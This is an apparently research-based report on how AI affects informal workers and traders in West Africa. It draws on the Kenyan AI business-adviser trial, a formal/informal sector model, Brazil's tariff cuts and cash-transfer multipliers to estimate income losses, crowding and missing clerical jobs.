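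AI already affects manual informal workers every day in ride-hailing and delivery. People still do the driving, but software assigns the trips and sets the fares. A box in the World Bank's report discusses how AI amplifies these platforms' market power. Suppose a motorcycle rider in Lagos carries a passenger for 1,000 naira, spends 400 on fuel and upkeep, and pays the platform a 20 per cent commission. She keeps 400. If the platform raises its commission to 25 per cent, she keeps 350, an eighth less.

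Ride-hailing software has not displaced riders in the main sense, because they still do all the riding. But riders used to find their own passengers and bargain over the fare, and the software now finds the passengers and sets the fare. A rider who earned more than others because she knew where passengers waited may lose that advantage. In a study by Kanazawa and colleagues, which the World Bank summarises, an AI navigation system for taxi drivers narrowed the productivity gap between skilled and less skilled drivers by 14 per cent. The less skilled drivers gained, but where passengers are scarce, some of their extra trips would otherwise have gone to the more skilled drivers.

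Software has automated the part of informal drivers' work that involves information and left them with the physical part. Whether this has reduced their incomes depends on commissions, the number of riders competing for trips and the extra passengers an app attracts. Platforms hold the records that would answer the question. If the software has reduced incomes, that would be early evidence for the manual-informal claim, even though no robot was involved.

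### Losses that leave no record

The record of job losses favours the cognitive-formal claim because formal layoffs are better documented, which has little to do with AI. Kenyan labour law required Sama to give formal notice to 1,108 people, so newspapers could report the exact number. If 1,108 typists, tutors and designers in Nairobi had each lost half their customers in the same month, no employer would have reported it, and labour surveys would still have counted them all as employed under the one-hour rule.

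The main research methods largely miss informal workers. Payroll records cover employees of formal firms, and online advertisements cover employers who recruit on the internet. In the imaginary city of 1,000 workers, 800 are informal, and most of them got their work through a relative, a neighbour or their own savings. A study that finds displacement only among formal office workers may have examined only those workers. Informal cognitive workers are the most likely to have suffered unmeasured losses, since they do the tasks that chatbots do best and their customers can switch to a chatbot without telling anyone.

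Jobs that are never created are even harder to count. Olubiyi thinks the main danger for Nigeria is that new supermarkets and warehouses will open with fewer cashiers and clerks than they would once have needed. According to AfricaBusiness.com, Africa creates about 3 million formal jobs a year, while 10 to 12 million young people enter the labour force. If AI reduced job creation by 5 per cent, 150,000 people a year, fewer than 2 per cent of new entrants, would miss out on a formal job, and most would not know that the job could have existed.

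Even a large fall in hiring would take years to show up in a labour survey. Suppose a tenth of the clerks in Ghana's towns leave their jobs each year and employers normally replace them all. If AI led employers to cut hiring by a fifth from now on, the number of clerks would be 2 per cent lower after one year and about 7 per cent lower after four. The official estimate of urban clerks moved by 7 per cent between two quarters of 2025, probably by chance. Over those four years, one in five of the people who would have become clerks would instead appear in the survey as traders, teachers or unemployed graduates.

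## Field experiments: which informal workers gain from AI tools

The payroll records and surveys that miss informal workers' losses to AI also miss their gains, but field experiments can measure both. Researchers randomly choose who gets an AI tool and later ask both groups what they earned, so any difference should come from the tool or from chance.

### An AI adviser for 640 Kenyan businesses

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial, run in Kenya in 2023, with 640 small business owners recruited through a Facebook advertisement that did not mention AI. The typical owner was 26, held a college degree and had run the business for a year. Most sold food, clothing or farm products, and about 2 per cent worked in transport. Their profits averaged about 19,550 shillings ($120) a month.

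Half the owners got free access to an adviser on WhatsApp that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4. The others got links to the ILO's business guides, which the researchers expected few owners to read. Because both groups received something, neither had more reason than the other to report good figures to please the researchers.

The researchers instructed the adviser to avoid costly or high-tech ideas and to answer each question with three to five suggestions. Owners could type a number to learn more about a suggestion. A milk seller who asked what else to sell picked "Dairy Products" from the list, tried cheese and yoghurt, and reported that customers did not like them. When the seller asked again, the adviser's first suggestion was to make cheese.

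Owners had the adviser from August 2023 and answered four more surveys by early November, so the findings cover less than three months. The researchers combined weekly and monthly sales and profits into one index, measured in standard deviations, and split the owners at the median of their earlier performance.

| Owners | Effect of the adviser (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval | Approximate change in sales or profit |
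|---|---|---|---|
| All | +0.05 | −0.06 to 0.16 | Too small to tell from zero |
| Weaker half | −0.09 | −0.15 to −0.03 | 8 to 10% lower |
| Stronger half | +0.19 | −0.02 to 0.38 | 15% higher |

The average effect could still matter to an owner. Among owners with the guides, monthly profit after the rollout averaged about 25,700 shillings, with a standard deviation of about 28,000. If the index result applied to monthly profit alone, the interval for all owners would run from a loss of about 1,700 shillings a month to a gain of about 4,500. That range includes the gains that human business trainers usually achieve, at a cost of hundreds of dollars per person, compared with a few dollars for the adviser.

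The loss among weaker businesses is better established than the gain among stronger ones. In the appendix to the published version, Otis and colleagues correct for testing several groups at once. The corrected p-value, roughly the chance of seeing a difference this large if the adviser had no effect, is 0.02 for the loss and 0.09 for the gain, against a usual threshold of 0.05. The estimated gain also fell from just over 20 per cent in an early abstract to about 15 per cent in a later version.

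AI harmed a weaker owner who lost income this way, but it did not displace her, because no technology took over her work. Neither rival claim covers this kind of loss.

### Did the owners choose different advice?

In their February 2024 draft, Otis and colleagues argued that weaker owners did worse because they sought help with harder problems. The published version replaces this explanation. After sorting the conversations by topic, the researchers found that stronger and weaker owners asked about similar things and received similar advice, but acted on different parts of it.

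Stronger owners picked ideas that suited their business. *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, describes a cybercafe owner who began renting out gaming accessories and a car-wash owner who sold cold drinks to waiting customers. Weaker owners more often followed generic advice to cut prices or advertise, which reduced their margins without bringing in enough new customers.

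The main evidence comes from owners' descriptions of the changes they had made, which Otis and colleagues searched for words that suggest discounts or advertising. Among weaker owners, 41 per cent of those without the adviser used such words, and the adviser raised the share by 12 percentage points. It had no clear effect among stronger owners.

But 55 per cent of the stronger owners without the adviser also used these words, so the adviser raised weaker owners' use of discounts and advertising to about the same rate. The explanation works only if these tactics hurt weak businesses more than strong ones, or if weak owners carry them out badly, and the trial tested neither possibility. The search is also crude, because it counts any word containing "offer", so a shop that starts "offering after sales service" appears to be discounting.

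The researchers arrived at this explanation after seeing the results. Before the trial ended, they had planned survey questions on seven possible causes, including management habits, use of time and willingness to try new things. The answers showed no consistent pattern, so the researchers then examined the text of the conversations.

Differences in cash could explain the split as well as differences in judgement do. The trial sorted owners by sales and profits, and an owner with more cash can buy gaming accessories or wait a month for an advertisement to pay off. A weaker owner may need this week's takings to buy next week's stock. One way to separate these explanations would be to randomly assign a version of the adviser that never suggests price cuts.

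The tool's design probably matters too. Klinger (2024), in *Kenya AI Mentor (Otis et al) Revised*, compares the Kenyan adviser to a brainstorming engine, which suits people who can already tell good ideas from bad. Klinger, who leads a similar project called MAIA, adds that Otis had tested a differently designed mentor on similar owners and got quite different results. David Holtz, one of the trial's researchers, told Columbia Business School that there is some evidence that human coaches help owners use AI advice better.

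### What counting users leaves out

The organisations that run AI advisers usually publish figures on use. The ILO's adviser, SABY, works on WhatsApp and builds on its business course, Start and Improve Your Business. *Africa's Informal Businesses Need an AI Dividend They Can Count* (Tsipursky, 2026) reports that 838 entrepreneurs had exchanged more than 64,000 messages with SABY by July 2026. That is about 76 messages each, including SABY's replies, so many users evidently found it worth talking to. Tsipursky points out that the figures do not show whether they earned more.

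The Kenyan trial gives a reason to take this warning seriously. Among owners who used the adviser, the weaker ones, who lost money as a group, sent it an average of 18.7 messages, compared with 15.5 for the stronger ones.

Some organisations measure income, but only among their own users. Educate!, which trains young people to run businesses, reports that incomes rose by 62 per cent among those who used its AI coach in Kenya. It compared incomes before and after a business bootcamp, so the figure includes any effect of the bootcamp itself.

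MAIA's *AI business coaching* page, by the makers of the software behind SABY, reports that sales rose by an average of about $11 a month. This average is based on 239 people who answered a survey inside the chat, out of more than 13,600 the service had reached, mostly in Latin America. People who found the advice useless had probably stopped chatting before the survey, so the average may overstate the gain.

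In Kenya, average monthly profit rose by 37 per cent among owners with the adviser, from about 19,000 to 26,000 shillings, and by 28 per cent among owners with the guides. With only a before-and-after comparison of the first group, the researchers could have attributed the whole 37 per cent gain to AI, although profits rose about three-quarters as much among owners without the adviser. Most of these businesses were young, and young businesses that survive tend to grow.

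### Trials that have yet to report

Several newer trials have comparison groups and could show whether the Kenyan results hold elsewhere. Anderson and colleagues are working with business owners in Kampala (*Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda*, 2026). Bhattacharya, Roessler and Tibanywana are testing a voice assistant in Tanzania (*The Effects of Voice-Based Digital Training and Generative AI on the Self-Employed*, 2026). J-PAL's *AI Saathi* describes a pilot in Pakistan of a tool for people who cannot read. Cirera and colleagues are studying informal firms specifically (*The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia*, 2026).

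| Place | People in the trial | AI tool | Earnings measured | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uganda | 332 small-business owners | Language model adapted to advise on customers and marketing | Sales and profits | Runs to the end of 2027 |
| Tanzania | 3,000 current and aspiring owners | Voice assistant in Kiswahili, reached by a free phone call | Weekly income, as a secondary outcome | Results due in 2027 |
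| Pakistan | 200 clients of a rural programme | Business advice, emotional support or both | Profitability | Pilot for a larger trial |
| Indonesia | Informal firms | Business tools, with messages about registration and industry benchmarks | Sales and profits | Final survey in 2027 |

The Tanzanian trial comes closest to studying the workers whom text-based advisers leave out. One group of 750 people could ask the assistant questions in five free calls a month for six months. A second group got recorded lessons about loans and mobile payments, a third got both, and a fourth got neither. The third group was of little use for judging the assistant, because few people in it reached the assistant from its place in the phone menu.

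Even so, the trial may not settle whether the assistant raises incomes. The researchers aim to interview about 1,200 people at the end, enough to detect a difference of about 0.23 standard deviations between one group and the control group. That is larger than either effect in Kenya, so if the assistant changed incomes as much as the Kenyan adviser did, the survey could easily miss it. The Ugandan trial has about half as many owners as the Kenyan one, so its margins of error are about 40 per cent wider, other things being equal.

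The new trials will last longer, which may matter as much as their size. Mehmood (2024), in *Short messages fall short for micro-entrepreneurs*, tested business lessons sent by text message in Kenya, without AI. After three months, owners knew more and their businesses were doing better, especially those of younger owners. All the owners stopped using the lessons within five months, and after a year the gains had disappeared. Otis and colleagues stopped measuring at about the stage when the text-message lessons still seemed to be working.

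### Owners, employees and people who cannot read

The Kenyan trial measured owners' profits after they had paid their workers, so its index could rise either because an owner sold more or because she let an assistant go. Employees make up about a third of informal workers worldwide, and for now there is little reason to assume that they share in what owners earn from AI. Own-account workers, who have no employees, keep all of any gain and bear all of any loss from bad advice. In Indonesia, Cirera and colleagues are measuring employment as well as profits.

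The Kenyan owners' schooling limits how far the results apply. Nine in ten had at least started college, so even most of the weaker half had far more education than the typical West African trader. Traders with less schooling could lose more than the Kenyan owners did if people learn to judge advice in school. But if they learn it through experience, a woman who has sold cloth in Accra for twenty years may be better at ignoring a bad suggestion than a graduate with a one-year-old shop. The trial cannot show which is true because so few of its owners had long experience or little schooling.

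The first obstacle for most traders is access to the tool. WhatsApp needs a smartphone and data, and few traders or drivers in the poorer West African countries have internet at home. Women in sub-Saharan Africa are 29 per cent less likely than men to use mobile internet, according to ICTworks, a site about technology in development work. Since most traders are women, text-based advisers are likely to first reach the minority of traders with better internet access. A free voice line works on any phone. But the Partnership for Economic Inclusion (2026) found that no single channel suits everyone, and that people start using digital coaching largely because someone they trust introduces them to it.

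AI tools that do one narrow job may spread their gains more evenly than AI advisers do. In the MIT Sloan article, Otis and colleagues note that in studies of tasks such as writing emails, the people who had struggled most before using AI gained the most, because they could use its text almost unchanged. Adding up a day's sales or translating a message to a supplier is more like writing an email than deciding what to sell is. On this reasoning, a bookkeeping or translation tool should help weaker traders more than the Kenyan AI adviser did.

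Part of that gain would come at the expense of the typists and bookkeepers who now do those jobs for traders.

### One trader's gain and her rivals' losses

A trader can also gain at the expense of those around her. Suppose ten women sell fruit in one lane of a market, each with sales of 1,000 shillings a day, and one uses AI advice to raise her sales by 15 per cent. If shoppers spend no more on fruit than before, her extra 150 shillings come from the other nine, who each lose about 17. That is less than 2 per cent of their sales, which is too little to notice.

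Other gains create something new. One Kenyan owner found another source of electricity to use during blackouts and could serve people who might otherwise have gone without. Price cuts are a mixed case, since customers pay less but rivals lose trade.

The Kenyan owners lived all over the country, so Otis and colleagues think it unlikely that the stronger ones took customers from the weaker ones in the trial. They acknowledge that rivals outside the trial may have lost sales, which they cannot check with their data. They also warn that the results may not hold if most businesses used AI. Everyone might then adopt the same good practices and compete away the profits, or traders might learn from each other and all do better.

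The trials in Uganda and Tanzania are not designed to answer this either, because both assign the tool to individuals. A better design would randomly choose whether all, half or none of the traders in each market get the tool. If traders without the tool earned less in the markets where half had it than in the markets where nobody did, the difference would measure how much income users had taken from them.

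### The projection of 40 million jobs

The African Development Bank (2025) projects that Africa's GDP will reach $4.23 trillion in 2035 on its current path and could reach $5.23 trillion with AI. BusinessDay reports that the Bank also expects 35 to 40 million new digital jobs by then. The consulting firm Bazara Tech carried out the study, and iAfrica reports that the estimate assumes "inclusive deployment" of AI.

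The projected extra trillion dollars depends on digital infrastructure, a skilled workforce, data that different systems can share, systems people trust and enough capital. Most West African cities lack several of these, so the projection describes what might happen if governments and investors supplied them within ten years. GDP would have to grow about two percentage points faster every year than on the current path.

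The jobs figure is just as demanding, because 40 million jobs in ten years is 4 million a year, and Africa now creates about 3 million formal jobs a year. If the new digital jobs were formal, the continent would have to more than double its rate of formal job creation. If many were informal, such as freelance design or data labelling, they would be in the kind of work where losses to AI are easiest to see so far.

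New digital jobs also do not necessarily raise total employment. A bank that hires ten data analysts and leaves thirty teller posts unfilled has created ten digital jobs but employs twenty fewer people. The Bank seems to regard the effect on informal workers as an open question. In September 2026, according to Tsipursky, it sought a consultant to study how AI could affect informal employment, including through competition and displacement.

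Retail, the part of the projection most relevant to traders, accounts for $140 billion of the extra output. The Kenyan trial included many shopkeepers and food sellers and found no detectable average gain. Models have improved in the three years since, so their advice may be better now. But sales that one trader takes from another add nothing to GDP, so to reach $140 billion, AI would have to help shops and stalls sell more in total or sell the same goods at lower cost.

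## Models and past shocks: how losses and gains would spread

If a bank in Accra stops hiring clerks, the women who sell lunch outside the branch may lose income, although no AI tool does any of their work. This is not displacement in the sense used for the two claims, but it could affect many more people than the loss of office jobs does, because most workers in a West African city make their living by selling to one another and to the few people who draw salaries.

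A clerk who loses her job, or a school leaver who never gets one, still needs an income. Selling is among the easiest work to start, so more sellers share the same customers. Households that lose a salary also buy less cooked food and fewer haircuts, dresses and taxi rides, and they send less money to relatives. Suppose a clerk earning the average formal Gambian wage of 12,753 dalasi a month sends a tenth of it to her mother, who has a stall and earns the self-employed average of 4,609. If the clerk loses her job and stops sending money, her mother loses more than a fifth of her income.

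Gains can spread in the same ways. A bank that replaces clerks with software saves their wages. If it cuts its fees, its customers have more to spend at the same stalls, and if it expands, it hires other people. If the savings go to foreign shareholders or a foreign software company, the city gets little back.

### A model with a formal and an informal sector

*Cheaper AI, More Informality*, by Montes-Rojas, Toledo and Rodriguez Repeti, simulates what happens to both kinds of work when imported AI gets cheaper. It adds two sectors to the type of model that central banks use to study recessions.

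Formal firms make goods that they can sell abroad. They combine physical capital $K$ with a bundle $Z$ of imported AI $M$ and formal workers $L_f$:

$$Y_f=K^{\alpha}Z^{1-\alpha},\qquad Z=\left[\theta M^{\rho}+(1-\theta)L_f^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho},\qquad \rho=\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}$$

The important number is $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution between AI and formal workers. If AI becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages, firms use $\sigma$ per cent more AI per worker. As AI gets cheaper, the workers' share of what firms spend on the bundle shrinks if $\sigma$ is above 1 and grows if it is below 1.

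Informal firms use only labour, and their output is $Y_i=L_i^{\gamma}$, with $\gamma$ set at 0.65. Doubling the number of informal workers raises output by only 57 per cent. These firms sell things people cannot import, such as haircuts and cooked meals.

Workers move freely between the sectors until both pay the same:

$$W=p_i\,\gamma\,L_i^{\gamma-1}$$

$W$ is the wage and $p_i$ is the price of informal goods. This condition makes informal work a buffer. If formal firms need fewer workers, the rest move into informal work, where each extra worker adds less output and pushes down the price. In the main version of the model, households split their spending between formal and informal goods in nearly fixed proportions, so if total spending does not change, a 1 per cent rise in the number of informal workers lowers the pay of each by about 1 per cent.

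The economists chose the other numbers to resemble a typical Latin American economy, with half the workers informal and a weight $\theta$ of one tenth for AI in the bundle. Nobody has measured $\sigma$ for AI in Latin America, so they took a range of 0.8 to 1.6 from indirect evidence on exposure. They simulated one case where AI replaces workers ($\sigma=1.5$) and one where it complements them ($\sigma=0.8$).

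### What happens when AI gets cheaper

In the main simulation, the price of AI falls by 1 per cent and then slowly returns to its old level. The table adds up the changes over the five years after the drop. The figures are in thousandths of the model's own units, so only their signs and relative sizes mean much.

| Outcome | AI replaces workers ($\sigma=1.5$) | AI complements workers ($\sigma=0.8$) |
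|---|---|---|
| Formal employment | −0.1 | +0.9 |
| Informal employment | +0.5 to +0.6 | +1.1 to +1.3 |
| Real wage | +4.5 | +16.6 to +16.7 |

Informal employment grows in both cases, so a rise in informal work would not by itself show that AI had displaced anyone. Even where AI replaces workers, informal employment grows by five or six times as much as formal employment shrinks. Most of the extra informal work comes from people working more because pay and demand have risen.

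Wages rise in both cases partly because of the model's assumptions. In the model, formal firms compete, sell at a world price and pay a return on capital that foreign lenders largely determine, so in the long run any saving from AI goes to wages. A bank with few competitors could instead keep the saving as profit.

Formal jobs begin to fall only when $\sigma$ is above about 1.35, rather than at 1, because cheaper AI also attracts investment and lets formal firms sell more. The threshold rises to about 1.88 if customers switch easily between formal and informal goods. If customers want the two in fairly rigid proportions, formal employment falls at first even when $\sigma$ is 0.8. Richer households then want more informal services, which need more workers.

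In a less reassuring simulation, firms rely more heavily on AI although it has become no cheaper, perhaps because managers are following a fashion. Formal employment, informal employment and wages all fall, whatever the value of $\sigma$. The informal sector doesn't absorb the displaced workers, because their households have less money to spend in it.

The size of these effects is uncertain. Montes-Rojas and colleagues compare the results with a range based on de Souza's research on software adoption, and the simulated fall in formal employment is at most half the smallest estimate in that range. They also find that overall welfare rises by 0.04 per cent in the replacement case and 0.52 per cent in the complementary one. The model has a single household that supplies all the labour in the economy, so these averages cannot show whether others gain because clerks lose.

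### When nine in ten workers are already informal

The same loss of formal jobs dilutes informal incomes less in a West African city than in a Latin American one. If ten of a city's 1,000 workers move from formal to informal work, the informal workforce grows by 1.1 per cent in a West African city where nine in ten workers are informal, and by 2 per cent in a Latin American city where half are. But the West African city has far fewer formal jobs to lose. Those ten jobs are a tenth of its formal employment, compared with a fiftieth in the Latin American city.

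Displaced workers themselves would lose much more than they do in the model, where a clerk who becomes a trader earns the same as before. In The Gambia, informal workers earn on average 59 per cent less than formal ones.

The threshold of 1.35 probably does not apply either. It depends on formal firms selling more abroad as their costs fall, but in West African cities most formal jobs are in government, schools, banks and companies that serve local customers. For an industry with a limited market, labour economists have a standard result. If wages stay the same and customers get the whole saving, the number of workers changes by a factor of

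$$c^{\,\sigma-\varepsilon}$$

where $c$ is the new cost per unit divided by the old one and $\varepsilon$ is the price elasticity of demand from the example of the bank clerk. Jobs fall whenever $\sigma$ is larger than $\varepsilon$. Suppose a bank spends nine-tenths of its money on clerks and a tenth on AI, the price of AI halves, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.5. The bank then needs about 8 per cent fewer clerks if $\sigma$ is 1.5. It needs about 2 per cent fewer even if $\sigma$ is 0.8, the value at which formal employment grows in the main simulation.

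In Nigeria a falling naira could delay all this, as it does for robots.

Output gains may also create fewer formal jobs than the model suggests. Cunningham, Newhouse and colleagues (2024), in *Urban Informality in Sub-Saharan Africa*, studied household surveys from 26 countries. In the five countries they could follow over time, faster growth was not associated with a fall in informality during the 2010s. They think formal private firms are unlikely to grow fast enough in the short run to employ migrants, new workers and current informal workers. A displaced clerk in such a city would struggle to find formal work again.

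### Brazil after its tariff cuts

No country has yet lost enough office jobs to AI to show where the workers go. Brazil's tariff cuts are the best-documented comparison, because they were a sudden shock to formal workers and the country kept records of those workers for decades. Between 1990 and 1995 Brazil cut its average import tariff from 30.5 to 12.8 per cent. Tariffs on clothing and rubber fell by more than 30 percentage points, while those on farm products hardly fell.

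Dix-Carneiro and Kovak (2017), in *Margins of Labor Market Adjustment to Trade*, compared regions that the tariff cuts hit hard with regions that they hardly touched. A region's tariff cut was roughly the average of the cuts in its trade-exposed industries, weighted by each industry's share of those workers. If half of them made clothes and half farmed, the region's cut was about 15 points. If a tenth made clothes and the rest farmed, it was about 3. The government mostly cut whichever tariffs were highest, and these followed a pattern that dated from 1957, so the cuts had little to do with how each industry was doing at the time.

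Official job records track formal workers from 1986 to 2010. Workers from the harder-hit regions spent less and less of their time in formal jobs, and they did not move to places that were doing better. People who had worked in shops and other services, which did not compete with imports, lost about as much as factory workers. This is good evidence that losses spread to workers whom the original shock did not directly affect.

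The job records leave out informal workers, so the researchers used censuses to track them. By 2000 the harder-hit regions had more people without any work and more people in informal work. By 2010 the extra joblessness had gone, entirely because informal employment had risen. *Trade Reform and Regional Dynamics* shows that the gap in formal jobs and pay was still there 20 years after the cuts began. It attributes the long decline to the slow adjustment of capital. When a factory's market shrinks, firms keep the factory but stop replacing its machines, so the demand for workers falls a little further each year.

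If AI works in the same way, a study that looks for effects after three or four years would miss most of them.

The Brazilian evidence for crowding is weaker. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak found no statistically significant long-run effect on informal earnings, which surprised them because formal earnings had fallen. If newcomers had divided up the same customers, informal earnings should have dropped. One possible explanation is that the newcomers had more schooling than existing informal workers, which raised average earnings while others earned less. Censuses do not follow individuals, so they cannot show whether this happened.

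Economists also disagree about how much the tariff cuts raised informality. *The Distributional Impacts of Trade*, a World Bank review, cites research by Bosch, Goñi and Maloney, who attribute the rise in Brazil's informality between 1983 and 2002 much more to higher labour costs and less flexible rules than to the tariff cuts. In Vietnam, a trade agreement with the United States drew workers from informal into formal factories, so a foreign shock can create formal jobs as well as remove them.

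The review finds more support for the idea that informal work acts as a buffer, employing people who would otherwise have no work. *Enforcement of Labor Regulation and the Labor Market Effects of Trade*, by Ulyssea and Ponczek, uses the same tariff cuts to study whether informality reduces job losses in bad times, and the review counts the paper as evidence that informality may do so. Dix-Carneiro and Kovak conclude that policies against informal work could leave more people with no work at all after a shock. A West African city would be taking this risk if it cleared hawkers off its streets while its banks were cutting staff.

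Workers would probably move into informal work faster in West Africa than in Brazil. The United Nations Department of Economic and Social Affairs (UN DESA, 2025) notes that most workers in countries with high poverty cannot afford to stay unemployed. Graduates whose families can support them are the most likely exception.

### How spending spreads: an experiment in Kenya

Ordinary statistics cannot show how much a trader loses when her customers lose their salaries, because incomes rise and fall together for many reasons. Egger, Haushofer and colleagues (2022), in *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers*, measured the opposite case, in which customers gain income. Between 2014 and 2017 the charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,500 poor households in a rural part of western Kenya. One of the researchers, Paul Niehaus, co-founded the charity, though the team registered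 the trial and published its analysis plans.

The researchers randomly chose which of 653 villages got the money. They also varied the share of villages that got it in each group of neighbouring villages, from one-third to two-thirds, to see whether people without a transfer did better when more of their neighbours had one. The money equalled more than 15 per cent of the local economy in the villages that received it.

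A year and a half after the transfers began, households that had received nothing were spending 13 per cent more than they would otherwise have done, about the same increase as the recipients. Each dollar given raised total local income by about $2.50. This is close to what simple arithmetic predicts. Households spent about 76 cents of each extra dollar on things that local people produced, those people spent 76 per cent of what they earned, and so on:

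$$0.76+0.76^2+0.76^3+\dots=\frac{0.76}{1-0.76}\approx 3.2$$

Six rounds of spending already add up to about $2.55.

Prices rose by only 0.1 per cent on average. The researchers cautiously suggest that many businesses had time to spare. The average firm outside farming had 1.9 customers an hour, so it could serve more people without hiring anyone or buying equipment. If the same is true of West African market stalls, a fall in spending would mean longer waits between customers rather than lower prices, so shoppers would gain little.

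Other findings suggest that traders might lose less than the overall figure implies. Households that received no transfers got about four-fifths of their extra income from wages and only about a sixth from farm and business profits, so a stall owner's helper may lose more from a fall in trade than the owner does. Recipients gave very little of the money directly to other households, so in these villages the gains spread through purchases rather than gifts. A salary differs from a single payment because relatives may rely on a share of it every month.

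A city also keeps less of the money than a village does. Kenyan businesses said 88 per cent of their customers came from their own village or the surrounding group of villages. When a household in Accra spends less on imported rice or phone data, much of the loss falls on people outside the city.

### Ten clerks lose their jobs

The illustrative city of 1,000 workers has about 20 formal clerks. If AI led employers to cut ten of those jobs, a large shock, the city would lose 1 per cent of its jobs. If each clerk earned the Gambian average for formal workers, the lost pay would be 127,530 dalasi a month, or about 1.9 per cent of the city's earnings.

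How much of this money comes back depends on who gains from AI. The World Bank estimates that AI could noticeably raise productivity in 16.2 per cent of jobs in developing countries, not far below the 18.7 per cent in rich ones. *Aggregate Gains from AI and Their Distribution* (2026), an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, values the time AI saves worldwide at $2.7 trillion a year, or 3.4 per cent of GDP. Its index of concentration is close to 1 in developing countries, where a small group of professionals so far accounts for almost all the value, compared with an average of 0.4 to 0.5 in rich countries. AI use also broadens more slowly where English is not an official language, which puts Dakar and Abidjan at a disadvantage to Accra and Lagos.

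Even a small group can help traders if its members spend their gains locally. In the earlier count, 58 formal cognitive workers in the city had exposed jobs and internet access. If the ten clerks are among them and the other 48 each earn a tenth more, the city gets back about 61,000 dalasi a month, nearly half of what it lost.

The table shows three possible outcomes for the 269 informal traders, who start out earning the Gambian self-employed average of 4,609 dalasi a month. The outcomes depend on two assumptions: that these traders receive 30 per cent of any change in local income, slightly more than their 27 per cent share of the workforce, and that former clerks who take up trade split the existing customers equally with the traders already there.

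| | Savings return in full | About half returns | Nothing returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money that comes back, as a share of lost pay (%) | 120 | 50 | 0 |
| Former clerks who take up trade | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Change in local income per dalasi lost or gained | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Traders' combined monthly income (dalasi) | 1,247,000 | 1,221,000 | 1,144,000 |
| Average income per trader (dalasi) | 4,637 | 4,455 | 4,101 |
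| **Change per trader (%)** | **+0.6** | **−3.3** | **−11.0** |

In the left-hand column, the clerks find other salaried work, and cheaper services add a little more than the city lost. In the middle column, the new competitors and the fall in spending do about equal harm. In the right-hand column, the fall in spending does about twice as much harm as the new competitors.

The right-hand column is close to an upper limit because it uses the Kenyan figure of 2.5, which comes from villages, and assumes that the newcomers bring no customers. It would also mean that the existing traders together lost about 137,000 dalasi a month, more than the 87,000 that the former clerks would lose after taking up trade. In the middle column, which is more plausible, each trader loses about 154 dalasi (roughly two US dollars) a month, and the traders together lose about a third of what the clerks were paid.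 A trader could not tell such a loss from an ordinary bad month, and a labour survey would not detect it.

The losses would also fall on different people from those who lost their jobs. About half of the clerks in Ghana's towns are women, but women make up most of the service and sales workers. Even if a cut in clerical jobs hit men and women equally, most of the further losses would therefore fall on women.

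If employers never create the ten jobs, traders keep their existing customers but miss the growth in trade that ten new salaries would have brought. They also face the same extra competition from school leavers who would have become clerks.

### Office careers that never begin

Gmyrek and colleagues worry more about those missing jobs than about present ones. In today's rich countries, clerical work gave many women their first paid job and let young people learn how an organisation runs. Gmyrek and colleagues warn of a "white-collar bypass", in which generative AI does most of this work before poorer countries have built up the offices that would have hired people for it. They compare it with premature deindustrialisation, the tendency of factory employment in poorer countries to peak earlier and at a lower level than in the first countries to industrialise.

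Their exposure figures show that in low-income countries fewer than 3 per cent of workers, both women and men, have jobs that lean towards automation, compared with about 10 per cent of women and 6 per cent of men in upper-middle-income countries. The share is also higher among young workers, at 10.4 per cent of those aged 16 to 35 compared with 4.3 per cent of those aged 56 to 65. If West African countries developed along the same path, the share of women in such jobs would more than triple, but if the bypass happens, most of those jobs will never exist.

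AI could prevent more clerical jobs from being created than exist today, even if no employer dismisses anyone. The illustrative city has 31 clerks, formal and informal. Suppose it grows to 2,000 workers over the next generation, and that without AI the share of clerks would have doubled to about 6 per cent, or about 120 clerks. If AI keeps the share at its current level, the city will have 62. The 58 missing jobs are nearly twice the number of clerks today.

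Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the IMF, warned in October 2026 that young people may lose the chance to gain experience as routine entry-level jobs disappear, according to allAfrica's *Ai to Affect 60 Percent of Global Jobs* (2026). She said that AI affects a smaller share of jobs in poor countries (23 per cent, compared with 60 per cent in advanced economies) because they are adopting it more slowly, not because their jobs are protected. If she is right, AI would affect clerks in Lagos later than clerks in London, but their jobs are no more secure.

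The evidence for the bypass is still indirect. Gmyrek and colleagues compare rich and poor countries at one point in time, which cannot show that poor countries would have followed the rich countries' path without AI. Ordinary office software had already reduced the need for typists and filing clerks, so a country that grew richer after 2000 would probably have hired fewer of them even without AI.

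Office work has also never been a main route into employment for women in West African towns. In Ghana's towns, far more women sell things or provide services than work as clerks. If most working Nigerians with a diploma or first degree are in informal jobs, as the survey figures suggest, AI would reduce an already small chance of getting office work.

AI could also open some careers. Gmyrek and colleagues cite studies in which AI lets less experienced people do work that once required an expert, and a clinic or law office that can use junior staff this way has a reason to hire more of them. South Africa's call centres are growing even though AI handles their routine calls. In both cases, new jobs depend on employers who want to expand, and a country with few such employers may get the automation without the jobs.

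A survey could test the argument by tracking the share of people aged 25 to 34 with post-secondary schooling who hold salaried office jobs. If that share stops rising while the economy grows, and the slowdown is greatest in occupations where AI can do most of the work, the bypass is probably under way. If the share falls equally in teaching and nursing, where AI cannot do most of the work, weak public finances are a likelier cause. The Ghanaian quarterly surveys ask about age, schooling and occupation, but their sample is so small that several years of data would have to be combined.

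### Who has something to fall back on

Formal clerks are more likely than informal workers to have severance pay, savings or a pension. Informal clerks, typists and undeclared bookkeepers could lose their work just as early and get no compensation.

Unemployment insurance would not reach most informal workers. Montes-Rojas and colleagues recommend stronger safety nets, but note that traditional insurance covers only formal workers and may miss the people displacement affects most. A trader whose sales fall by 3 per cent has not lost a job, so ordinary schemes would not pay her.

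Some informal workers are more vulnerable than others. Cunningham and colleagues found that most urban informal workers in the 26 countries they studied were not extremely poor and had mid-skilled occupations. About half were self-employed, and women were over-represented in this group. Young people were more likely than others to work without pay, often in a family business. When a family's stall earns less, an unpaid son or daughter has no wage to lose, but the family may stop paying school fees or expect more hours of work.

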